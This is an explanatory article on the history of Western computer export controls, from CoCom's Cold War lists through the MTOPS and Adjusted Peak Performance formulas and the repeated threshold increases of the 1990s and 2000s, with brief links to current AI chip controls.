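# Computer export thresholds from the Cold War to AI chips: how ordinary hardware overtook the limits

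## What were computer export controls, and how did they begin?

Computer export controls are legal rules that ban the sale of powerful computers to certain countries or require a government's permission for it. The United States and its allies applied them to the Soviet Union, China and the rest of the communist world from 1949. After the Cold War, they applied them to a less clearly defined group of countries that they suspected of seeking nuclear weapons or missiles. From the early 1990s, the rules depended on a single limit on computing speed, which ordinary processors kept exceeding. Governments raised the limit repeatedly and in 2006 dropped the metric on which it was based. The United States now restricts exports of chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), again with limits on performance.

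### Licences and dual-use goods

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular export. In the United States the Department of Commerce issues licences for most civilian goods, and for much of the Cold War its authority came from successive versions of the Export Administration Act. A company that wanted to sell a controlled computer abroad applied to the department and declared who would use the machine and for what. Officials considered the machine's specifications, the buyer, the stated use, and whether the buyer could get a comparable machine elsewhere. The Defense Department often wanted stricter licensing decisions than Commerce did.

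An export licence could come with conditions. For the largest machines, these "security safeguards" might mean round-the-clock surveillance, software that audited what the computer had done, or limits on who could use it, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the US government. American law also applied to resale, so a French firm that had bought an American computer under licence needed a new American licence to resell it. In 1996 the United States added a licence exception for computers, which lets exporters ship without applying for a licence if they certify that the sale meets published conditions.

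Computers came under these rules because they are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In *High-Performance Computing*, a paper from the early 1990s, Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists listed weapons design alongside weather analysis, car-crash simulation, oil prospecting and drug design. One machine could do all of these, and nothing in the hardware showed which it would do after delivery. So licensing officers cared a great deal about who the buyer was and worried about what happened after the sale.

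American governments were fairly consistent about which uses of exported computers they feared. In June 1991 the White House named nuclear weapons and missiles. The following March, *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (Bush, 1992) added cryptology (making and breaking codes), strategic defence and submarine warfare. Codebreaking benefits from fast computers because it often means trying enormous numbers of possibilities. Hunting submarines also takes a great deal of calculation, because a faint sound has to be picked out of the noise of the sea.

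The designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. By 2006, many experts thought an ordinary commercial computer was enough to design such a weapon. Fast computers help most with later, more refined generations of weapons. They also let a state replace some of its test explosions with simulations, which makes progress easier to hide. But simulations need data and computer codes that come partly from real tests, which few countries have carried out. A supercomputer was therefore much more useful to the Soviet Union or China than to a state starting from nothing.

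### CoCom

The United States could not run such a policy alone, since a buyer refused by an American supplier could try one in France or Japan. It therefore worked through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in which Western governments agreed limits on trade with the Eastern bloc from 1949 to 1994. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), written for Congress while CoCom was still secretive, gives the fullest early description. CoCom's founders settled its form in November 1949, and it began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. West Germany joined within months and Japan in 1953. By 1991 it had seventeen members, which were all the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

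The committee was not based on a treaty, and probably not on any written agreement. In the early years, American aid held it together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. That leverage weakened after 1955 as aid fell and trade grew, but the allies still found the committee useful.

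CoCom kept three shared lists. The lists for munitions and nuclear materials caused little argument. The third covered industrial goods with military potential, and computers were among its most frequent entries. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods on that list to a communist country unless the committee granted an exception. For less sensitive goods, they agreed to limit the quantity sold, or to monitor how the buyer used the goods and report the sale. From 1957, the same controls applied to the Soviet Union and China.

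Most of the business was done through exceptions. Member governments submitted their companies' requests, and CoCom delegates met weekly in Paris to consider them. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any government could block another's sale, but almost all requests passed. In 1977 the committee turned down 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The United States also made a large share of the requests, mainly because it led the world in computers and was often the only supplier. The value of computer sales approved as exceptions rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977, when computers made up more than half the value of all approved exceptions.

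The veto had no legal force. A government could declare a "national interest" exception and sell anyway, though a State Department official estimated that this had happened about twelve times in thirty years. Delay and suspicion did more harm. CoCom's rules asked for a decision within 18 days, with extensions, but the American review went through several departments and regularly overran. Some foreign businessmen concluded that the United States was holding up their sales to help its own firms. French officials complained more broadly that members would object to a rival's export until their own industry could offer the same product.

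CoCom closed in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to target. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps a common list of controlled goods that includes computers, but is much weaker. Members report certain sales and refusals to one another, and each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson stress that other members cannot overturn that decision, and that one member may make a sale another has just refused. The arrangement also has no declared target. Russia is a member, and because changes to the common list need every member's consent, its objections blocked all but minor changes in 2022 and 2023.

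### From case-by-case sales to the first personal computers

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly every computer bound for a communist country, and approval of individual sales depended on politics. In the mid-1970s, under President Ford, the government let Control Data Corporation, an American maker of large computers, sell several Cyber 17x systems to the Soviet oil and gas industries. It also approved computers for Soviet air traffic control and for a truck plant on the Kama River. Presidents Carter and Reagan then tightened the policy and cancelled several large sales in response to the Soviet Union's treatment of dissidents and its invasion of Afghanistan.

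One of Carter's decisions showed the limits of the United States acting alone. In July 1978 he refused Sperry-Univac, another American manufacturer, a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French company got the contract.

Personal computers made the blanket rule unworkable. Apple brought out its first commercially successful machine in 1977 and IBM followed in 1981. Within a few years factories in many countries were making millions of small computers, sold through more dealers than any government could watch. American defence officials complained that CoCom's list was ten years old and let powerful new machines through, according to a Wall Street Journal report of January 1984, *U.S. Argues for Curb on Western Exports Of Personal Computers*. They wanted to restrict 16-bit computers such as the IBM PC. Some allies replied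 that such machines were already everywhere and that controls should start with the newer 32-bit generation.

CoCom reached the compromise in July 1984, and it took effect on 1 January 1985. It classified computers by numerical measures, mainly the "processing data rate", the amount of data a machine could handle each second, and controlled machines with higher rates more strictly. Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*, gave the limits for the smallest machines, and Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, gave those for some of the larger ones.

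| Processing data rate (million bits per second) | Treatment of a sale to the Soviet bloc from January 1985 |
|---|---|
| Below 2, with memory of no more than 1.15 million bits | No licence needed |
| 5 to 15 | Each government decides, and reports its sales to CoCom monthly |
| 28 to 48 | CoCom reviews the sale for 30 days and leans towards approval if the buyer is suitable |
| 48 and above | All 15 members must agree, and any one can veto |

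Approval depended on more than the performance figures. A computer hardened for military conditions had little chance of approval, whatever its speed, and sales were supposed to go only to civilian users. Commerce officials admitted they were unsure what some terms in their own rules meant, such as "embedded", used for a computer built into another product.

Accounts differ on which computers the 1985 rules made freely exportable. *Building on the Basics*, written ten years later, cites the IBM PC-XT as one example. The San Francisco Chronicle's *New Export Rules for Computers* (1985), printed on the day the rules took effect, reported that the PC XT and Apple's Macintosh were still controlled. Sanger's *Soviets Seeking To Buy Personal Computers From West* (1985) described three levels of control. Only the simplest and mostly outdated machines needed no licence. The basic IBM and Apple models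 needed one, which officials expected to grant, and applications for the Macintosh and the IBM PC-AT also had to go to CoCom. The 1985 reports are the better guide, and they suggest that the first relaxation was narrower than people later remembered.

CoCom's reasoning mattered more than the extent of the change. It freed these machines because they were already made and sold all over the world, though few of those involved thought them harmless. Within weeks, Soviet buyers were asking Western companies for thousands of personal computers, apparently for schools and scientific institutes. One executive told Sanger that some would certainly end up with the military. Another thought "it would be a waste of everyone's time to try to stop them".

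In the summer of 1989 the Commerce Department used the same argument to free desktop computers ten times as powerful as those it had allowed before, while keeping controls on machines with Intel's fast 80386 processor. Weeks later it freed laptops and more powerful desktops, arguing that many countries outside CoCom already exported equivalent models. Then the Cold War ended, and the lists shrank quickly. CoCom cut its industrial list by a third in June 1990 and halved what remained in May 1991. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) announced that controls had ended on most of the computers America exported. Tech Monitor reported that Control Data's Cyber 960 was among the machines that no longer needed a licence. Fifteen years earlier, selling a Cyber to Moscow had required a decision by the US government.

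### Supercomputers: from a list of names to a number

Supercomputers were still few enough to track individually. Almost all of them came from American companies until the early 1980s, when Japanese manufacturers began to compete. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to control supercomputer exports together. CoCom dealt only with sales to communist countries, so its rules did not cover a non-communist state that wanted a supercomputer for a nuclear programme. The two governments agreed to coordinate sales to such buyers too.

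For its first seven years, the arrangement applied to a list of about ten named machines, the fastest in the world. New models joined the list once they passed 100 million floating-point operations per second, or 100 Mflops. (A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, the kind used in scientific work.) The US government published neither the list nor the rule. Commerce officials dealt informally with the few manufacturers and set the safeguards for each sale separately. American companies came to regard the decisions as arbitrary and suspected that the Japanese government was easier on its own firms.

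In 1988 Congress passed a trade act that required the Commerce Department to define a supercomputer. That December the department proposed a threshold of 160 Mflops, above which the control would apply. This was the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, the best-known supercomputer of its time. The first Cray-1 had gone to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in 1976, so weapons scientists had already been using that speed for twelve years.

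Manufacturers objected that the limit was too low. In January 1990 the department responded with three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, which it promised to review every year. The threshold that applied would depend mainly on the country of destination. The measure itself was also in doubt. *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (Bailey, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) records an April 1988 meeting at which specialists from NASA, the national laboratories and the National Bureau of Standards looked for something better than the theoretical data rate that export officials were using. In June 1990 CoCom adopted a new measure, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It could rate an office machine and a supercomputer on one scale, and for scientific computers one MTOPS was roughly equal to one Mflops.

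Meanwhile, the arrangement with Japan was becoming outdated. Several European companies that were not bound by it seemed ready to build supercomputers, relations with the East were improving, and the technology was changing faster than the agreement. American and Japanese officials renegotiated it between March and June 1991, replacing the list of names with a definition of a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) announced the result on 7 June. Sales to Western allies would become simpler. Sales to countries that raised a security or proliferation concern, including those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would face strict safeguards, and the two governments would consult each other before every such sale.

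The detailed American rules, published in 1992, set five levels of safeguard. Sales between the United States and Japan needed no safeguards. Close allies such as Britain and France had light requirements, and countries such as South Korea and Sweden had to provide a safeguards plan. Some other countries had to provide both a plan and a certificate from the importing government. For countries such as Iran, every safeguard applied and the United States would generally refuse the sale.

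Even with a published threshold, export licensing depended on politics as well as on a computer's capabilities. Nine days after announcing the agreement with Japan, the White House limited sales of high-performance computers to China because Chinese organisations had passed missile technology to other countries (Fitzwater, 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Constraints on Trade With China*). In February 1992, after China promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports, the United States began to lift those limits.

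In under a decade, export controls had moved from covering a whole category of goods to covering a few of the fastest machines by name, and then to a numerical performance threshold. The threshold clearly helped exporters, because manufacturers could work out in advance whether a new product needed a supercomputer licence. It also covered machines that officials had not yet heard of. But it could become outdated, because it stayed fixed until governments agreed to change it, whereas a list of the ten fastest computers would rise with the technology if someone kept it current. The initial threshold was close to the peak performance of a machine from 1976.

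People cite this history in debates about AI chips because CoCom was the longest attempt by one bloc to keep advanced technology from another. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry judge that it worked in practice, although officials complained about leaks throughout. They see similar weaknesses in today's chip controls, which also have no treaty behind them and depend on allies with their own commercial interests. They also note that CoCom's members often lost track of goods after they left the factory. They think the United States has a harder task now because Soviet computers rarely sold even within the Eastern bloc, while China exports worldwide, controls minerals that chipmakers need and recruits engineers from leading foreign firms. Their main advice is to enforce controls jointly and track the chips. Better enforcement would not have solved the narrower problem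 with the 195-MTOPS limit, which is whether a fixed level of performance can keep separating dangerous machines from ordinary ones.

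## How was a computer's power reduced to one number?

A computer has no single speed, because how fast it works depends on the program, the length of the numbers in it and how quickly data can reach the processor. Export limits based on speed needed an agreed measure, so officials adopted formulas that turn a machine's specification into one figure. From 1991 to 2006 they used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in MTOPS. Its replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). One teraflops is a trillion floating-point operations per second.

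### How CTP worked

The 2001 version of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US export regulations, gives the CTP method in full. The same method appears in *4. Computers*, part of the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list of December 1998, so a machine should have had the same rating in every member country.

The method treats a computer as a set of "computing elements", usually the arithmetic units inside its processors. A processor works in steps called clock cycles, 200 million of them a second at 200 megahertz. A chip that can do a floating-point operation and a whole-number operation in the same cycle has two elements. The exporter then calculates a single number for the computer in three stages.

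1. Find each element's rate, R, in millions of operations per second. For floating-point arithmetic, this is the speed of addition or multiplication, whichever is faster. For whole numbers it is a third of the speed of addition, so three additions count as one operation.
2. Correct for word length, WL, which is the number of bits in each number. An element's theoretical performance is TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96). A 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and an 8-bit operation as five-twelfths.
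3. Add up the elements, starting with the fastest: CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ. The fastest element counts in full. The coefficient C reduces the contribution of each of the others, and is 0.75 when the elements share memory.

A 200-megahertz chip of the mid-1990s might complete one 64-bit floating-point operation and one 32-bit whole-number addition per cycle. Its floating-point unit has a rate of 200, which needs no word-length correction. Its whole-number unit has a rate of 200/3, or 66.7, which the correction lowers to 44.4. The chip's rating is therefore 200 + 0.75 × 44.4, or about 233 MTOPS, which is above the 1991 supercomputer limit of 195 MTOPS. A server with four of these chips sharing one memory has eight elements and a rating of 200 + 0.75 × (3 × 200 + 4 × 44.4), or about 783 MTOPS.

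The discount was steeper for large machines in which each processor had its own memory. The coefficient was 0.75 up to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. For 256 elements of 100 MTOPS each, the simple sum is 25,600 MTOPS, but the CTP rating is at most 12,985. The discount presumably allowed for the time processors lose exchanging results, which grows with the number of processors. Links that carried less than 20 megabytes per second could lower the coefficient further. Computers connected only by an ordinary local network did not count as one machine, so ten of the four-chip servers on an office network would still have been ten separate machines of 783 MTOPS each.

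### Why regulators wanted a calculation on paper

A rating for export control had to be a single number that was easy to calculate, independent of software, and open to government audit. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a manual from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lists these requirements, as did its 1991 predecessor for CTP. Under either formula, a manufacturer could rate a computer before building the first one, and an official could check the result from the specification. If sales literature claimed that several units worked at the same time, the CTP calculation assumed that they did.

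The obvious alternative was to time the computer on a test program. In May 2000, the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a panel of industry and government specialists that advised the Commerce Department, considered Linpack, a widely used test in which a computer solves a large set of equations. But a computer's score changes with its operating system, and an exporter may not know which one the customer will use. Industry representatives added that manufacturers would never agree on a test and that designers could find ways around whichever one the government chose. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, better compilers (the programs that translate code for the machine) and software tuning can sometimes double a program's speed, so a measured score would also depend on how much effort had gone into raising it.

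GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes two simpler measures that the committee also considered. One was to count processors and require a licence for computers with, say, eight or more. This limit would not have needed raising each time chips became faster, but specialists could not agree on what counted as a processor. The other, which Japan used to assess the environmental effects of computers, compared a machine's power consumption with its MTOPS rating and the size of its case. The committee rejected it because two equally fast computers could get different results if one had a bigger case.

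### What the rating missed

Both formulas give a peak speed that the computer cannot exceed. To reach it, a program would have to keep every arithmetic unit busy in every cycle, but real processors spend much of their time waiting for data. GAO criticised MTOPS for ignoring the time needed to fetch data from memory, the way processors are connected, and the speed of the internal bus, the wiring that carries data between a computer's parts. It also said the measure depended heavily, "if not exclusively", on the processor's clock rate. That was an exaggeration, since the formula also counted operations per cycle, adjusted for word length and made some allowance for the links between processors.

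The allowance for links had become nearly useless, though, because it treated every link faster than 20 megabytes per second alike. By 2001 the same regulations separately controlled equipment for connecting computers, starting at 1.25 gigabytes per second, more than sixty times as fast. The formula could also lower the rating of computers whose processors had to take turns using a single channel to memory, but only if they rated 194 MTOPS or less without this correction, which was already below the 1991 definition of a supercomputer.

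In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together officials, industry representatives and academics to review MTOPS. They found that computer designs had become so varied that a delivered machine's performance could differ from its rating by up to a factor of two. They still thought MTOPS worked for a single computing element and needed only modest changes for machines with many elements. They also advised the government to review any such measure every two years. By 2000 the government and industry experts GAO consulted considered MTOPS no longer valid.

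A factor of two was a fairly small error given how quickly processors were improving. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one of 6,100 MTOPS that autumn. Within a year or two, new products could weaken a limit more than bad measurement could. The error mattered more to competing manufacturers, because one firm might need a licence for a computer no better than a rival's unrestricted model.

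During the 1990s, chipmakers added multimedia instructions to ordinary chips. These instructions process several short numbers at once and are useful for pictures and sound. CTP counted these operations, and so overstated the chips' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced CTP.

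Suppose the designers of the 200-megahertz chip add a multimedia unit that can perform eight 8-bit additions per cycle while the other two units keep working. The new unit's rate is 8 × 200/3, or 533, and the word-length correction lowers it to 222. That is more than the floating-point unit's 200, so the new unit comes first in the sum and counts in full. The chip's rating rises from 233 to about 406 MTOPS, although it is no faster at the 64-bit arithmetic used in most scientific simulation.

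CTP arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers. A vector processor can apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, while an ordinary "scalar" processor handles one or a few at a time. On many scientific problems, vector machines came much closer than scalar ones to their theoretical peak. The formula didn't account for this, so an expensive vector machine could have the same rating as a collection of cheap processors that did less useful work.

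### Could any single number have worked?

By 2001 MTOPS had few technical defenders, and the debate was over whether any number could replace it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that year that "neither MTOPS nor any other parameter constitutes an adequate measure of system performance", as quoted by McLoughlin and Fergusson. CSIS reasoned that high-performance computing no longer came mainly in single machines. Users could link many computers, and each computer's rating was a poor guide to what they could do together. CSIS wanted to abolish MTOPS and the Cold War system of computer export controls built around it.

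A Pentagon report of February 2001 also recommended replacing limits based only on processing power with controls on software, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001). This would have avoided the measurement problem. But most of the officials and industry representatives whom GAO had interviewed a few months earlier thought software controls would add little. In their view, secrecy rules, export controls or commercial owners already protected the software that could be protected, and nobody could control the rest. Anyone could download Linux for free, for example.

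Supporters of keeping MTOPS argued that governments could raise the limit as technology advanced, and that everyone involved could use the same scale for any type of computer. Some also said that an imperfect benchmark was better than none when there was no clear replacement.

CSIS was right that no single number can predict how well a computer will perform. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had similarly warned that a military program that had run on a machine with a certain MTOPS rating would not necessarily run on every machine with a higher rating, and might run on some with a lower one. But a licensing rule can work without precise predictions. It has to separate computers worth controlling from the rest, and it can tolerate some random error.

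The bias towards ordinary chips was harder to excuse. Any limit high enough to exempt an ordinary server from export controls also exempted a vector machine with the same rating, even though the vector machine was more useful to a weapons designer. The defenders therefore had a good argument for a common scale, but a weaker one for keeping MTOPS.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2004 the Defense and Energy departments tested computers and reviewed what their own scientists used. American officials concluded that the speed of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic was the most meaningful basis for export control. The advisory committee that had examined Linpack and processor counts then developed a formula. The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, and the members accepted it unanimously that December. The American rule took effect in April 2006.

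APP is much simpler than CTP. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the clock rate by the number of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications it can complete per cycle. The exporter then multiplies the result by a weight, W, and adds up the processors:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is the processor's floating-point rate in teraflops. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security based these weights on how the two kinds of machine performed across a range of applications, and called the lower one a rough approximation. A vector processor must have special instructions, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers (small storage areas inside the processor) that each hold at least 64 numbers. The multimedia units in ordinary chips at the time did not meet this definition.

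The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide gives the example of the AMD Opteron, an ordinary chip of the time with two processors, or "cores", on one piece of silicon. Each core ran at 2.6 gigahertz and completed two floating-point operations per cycle, so its rate was 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT per core and 0.00312 WT for the chip. The main control limit at the time was 0.75 WT. The table compares a server with two of these chips to other machines from the guide.

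| Machine | Rate per processor (teraflops) | Weight | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with four Opteron cores | 0.0052 | 0.3 | 0.00624 |
| 256 of these servers linked by Ethernet | 0.0052 | 0.3 | 0.00624 |
| Cray XT3 with 1,024 Opteron processors | 0.0052 | 0.3 | 1.60 |
| Cray X1E with 16 vector processors | 0.018 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Sun Fire T2000 server with eight whole-number cores | 0.00037 | 0.3 | 0.00011 |

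Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) corrected two biases in Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). It ignored short-word operations, so multimedia instructions no longer raised a chip's rating, and it weighted vector machines three times as heavily as other machines with the same peak speed. It also required fewer confidential details about a chip's design, and exporters could usually find what they needed in published specifications.

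APP still has the more basic faults of the earlier measure. It is a theoretical peak and does not account for memory or the speed at which data enter and leave the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered formulas that included memory or the links between processors, but rejected them because the terms were hard to define and manufacturers would have had to reveal more about their designs. Critics quoted by McLoughlin and Fergusson complained that a measure in teraflops would only replace one kind of relative speed with another.

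APP also kept CTP's treatment of linked computers. In the table, the Ethernet cluster and the Cray XT3 both have 1,024 cores of the same speed, but the XT3's rating is 256 times as high. The formula adds the XT3's processors together because they communicate over a custom Cray network, while a cluster on a standard network gets only the rating of its fastest server. The XT3 was probably better for problems in which processors constantly exchange results, but nothing suggests it was 256 times better. APP was cruder in one respect, because it dropped CTP's discount for each additional processor in a large machine. An XT3 with four times as many processors therefore has exactly four times the rating.

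The new formula also gave an APP of zero to any processor that could not do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, however quickly it handled shorter numbers. The Sun server in the table had eight cores for whole numbers but only one shared floating-point unit, so its rating was about a fourteenth that of a single Opteron core. Codebreaking relies largely on whole-number and logical operations, which CTP had counted and APP did not. A separate part of the control list covered computers built for codebreaking, which gave regulators some protection.

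Measuring computers by their 64-bit arithmetic made sense while scientific simulation was the main concern. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) reports that for about forty years a "flop" almost always meant an operation on 64-bit numbers. Newer chips use many shorter formats, so counting flops no longer compares them fairly. American rules gave shorter numbers partial credit under Composite Theoretical Performance and none under Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). Total Processing Performance, the measure now used for AI chips, again adjusts for word length. APP is still used for whole computers. It appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012), and *Classification Details* (2026), an online guide to the list, still includes the licence exception named after it.

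## How often were the thresholds raised, and how did they end?

Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush raised the American limit on computer exports seven times between September 1993 and January 2002. In 2006 the government switched the limit's unit from MTOPS to weighted teraflops, and it has raised the limit at least six times since.

### Three limits at the same time

Published accounts of the increases often seem to contradict one another, mainly because up to three limits applied at once.

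- The control-list level determined whether a computer was a controlled product at all. A company could sell a slower machine almost anywhere without a licence, except to countries under embargo.
- The licence-exception limit applied to faster machines and varied by country. Up to this limit, a company could use the licence exception of 1996 if it checked the buyer and kept records. Press reports of a new "threshold" usually meant this one.
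- The notification level dates from 1998 and covered sales to countries such as China, Russia and India. A company planning to sell a faster machine there without a licence had to tell the Commerce Department and wait ten days for objections.

In the autumn of 2000, an American company that wanted to sell a 20,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian university in Beijing had to give notice, but it needed to apply for a licence only if any of four government departments objected. The computer was well above the control-list level, which was then no more than 6,500 MTOPS, and above the notification level of 12,500, but below the licence-exception limit of 28,000.

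The table gives the three limits in MTOPS. The last three columns are for tier 3, the group of countries that included China, Russia and India. Most of the figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), which separates the limits more carefully than most accounts. A dash marks a limit that did not yet exist or is not known to have changed.

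| Announced | Control-list level | Licence-exception limit, civilian buyers | Licence-exception limit, military buyers | Notification level (date in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 194 | – | – | – |
| January 1996 | 260 by this date | 7,000 | 2,000 | – |
| February 1998 | 2,000 during 1998 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 (February 1998) |
| July 1999 | – | 12,300 | 6,500 (from February 2000) | 6,500 (February 2000) |
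| February 2000 | – | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 (August 2000) |
| August 2000 | – | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 (February 2001) |
| January 2001 | 6,500 by this date | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 (March 2001) |
| January 2002 | 12,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 (March 2002) |
| December 2003 | 190,000 (previously 28,000) | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

### The 1993 increase

In early 1993 American companies needed a licence to export computers rated above 12.5 MTOPS. A machine with a 33-megahertz Intel 486 chip reached that level, and a hobbyist could buy one for about $1,000, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). New chips from Intel and Digital Equipment were about to bring computers rated at up to 200 MTOPS to the general market. Erik Wemple, in a Washington Monthly article that strongly favours looser controls, says officials responded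 in August by raising the limit to 67 MTOPS and then discussed 110. HPC Select News still listed the limit as 12.5 at the end of September, so the August change may have been narrower than Wemple suggests.

The industry wanted much more. The Computer Systems Policy Project, an alliance of thirteen large computer companies, spent six weeks bringing chief executives to Washington. Its lobbyists warned that companies would ship tens of thousands of new machines by the end of the year and flood the Commerce Department with licence applications. The chairman of Silicon Graphics raised the matter with Clinton over lunch, and Clinton sent his aides a note asking for bolder action.

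On 29 September the White House gave the companies the figures they had asked for. It immediately freed computers up to 194 MTOPS, which covered every machine below the legal definition of a supercomputer, then 195 MTOPS. It also proposed that CoCom free computers up to 500 MTOPS, and it wanted to raise the supercomputer definition to 2,000 MTOPS.

The other two figures ran into difficulty. Japan protested that the United States had acted alone, and it raised its own supercomputer limit only to 1,500 MTOPS. The Commerce Department also used that limit from 1994. CoCom closed that year, and by 1996 the American control-list level was 260 MTOPS rather than 500, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

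HPC Select News reported that the first step would free $24 billion of exports from licensing, but the real figure was probably closer to $10 billion. Wemple puts all American computer sales abroad in 1992 at $30 billion and says a little over a third of them needed licences. Opponents cared more about who the buyers would be. Kenneth Timmerman, who had criticised earlier American sales to Iraq, called the change "an open invitation to proliferators everywhere".

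### Country tiers

In October 1995 Clinton announced a broader reform, which took effect the following January. It sorted countries into four tiers, with looser rules for those that officials trusted more. GAO lists six criteria for assigning a country to a tier: weapons programmes of concern, membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of its export controls, relations with the United States, United Nations sanctions, and licensing history.

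| Tier | Typical members in 1996 | Rule in January 1996 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No licence needed | Still in use |
| 2 | South Korea, most of Latin America, much of Asia and Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS | Raised to 20,000, 33,000 and 45,000; merged into tier 1 in 2001 |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and 45 others | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and from 2,000 for military ones | Still in use |
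| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Sales essentially banned | Label dropped in 2006; restrictions on these countries continued separately |

The 7,000-MTOPS limit followed a prediction in *Building on the Basics* that computers of that speed would be on sale everywhere by 1997. Countries could also change tier, and those that joined or moved towards NATO often did. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic entered tier 1 in 1999, Lithuania in 2001, Bulgaria in 2006, and Albania and Croatia in 2011. After a country changed tier, a computer that had needed a licence could go to the same buyer without one.

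The reform shifted much of the screening of buyers from officials to sellers. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in the 1995 financial year and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies shipped 77 of these machines to China and 19 to India without individual licences. The companies had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military. GAO pointed out that in China this could depend on information only the US government had.

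### The 1998 defence authorisation act

In 1997 several American computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute without a licence. Congress responded by tightening the rules for tier 3 in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* wrongly dates the restrictions to November 1998. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the act as partly a response to the Cox report, the result of a House inquiry into technology transfers to China, but the report came out eighteen months later.

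From February 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to check on every computer above that level after delivery, and exporters had to keep records and report their shipments. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* counted 938 proposed exports to supposedly civilian buyers under the new procedure.

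The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report on the availability of comparable computers from other countries, their possible military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new level took effect 180 days later. Removing a country from tier 3 required another report and a 120-day wait.

Inspectors could not keep up. In January 2002 a Commerce official told Congress that about 700 inspections were outstanding, including some for computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled. Congress had already loosened the rules in October 1999, when it agreed that the inspection level would rise with the notification level, and again a year later, when it cut the wait for a new notification level to 60 days.

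### Five increases in thirty months

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years. The computer industry lobbied for an increase in early 1999, but the Clinton administration held back to avoid partisan attacks. It announced one on 1 July, about five weeks after the Cox report. By then, leading Republicans were also asking for an increase. Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, wrote to Clinton demanding one. George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, and Christopher Cox himself spoke of the need to help the industry.

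John Podesta, the White House chief of staff, said he wanted to stop making "ad hoc judgments" about limits. He proposed basing controls on what was practical, since manufacturers were selling hundreds of thousands of microprocessors a month. The Defense Department refused to let the limits rise automatically with technology. Automatic increases would have spared the government repeated announcements but removed the Pentagon's regular opportunity to object. The department also insisted on keeping a lower limit for military buyers in tier 3.

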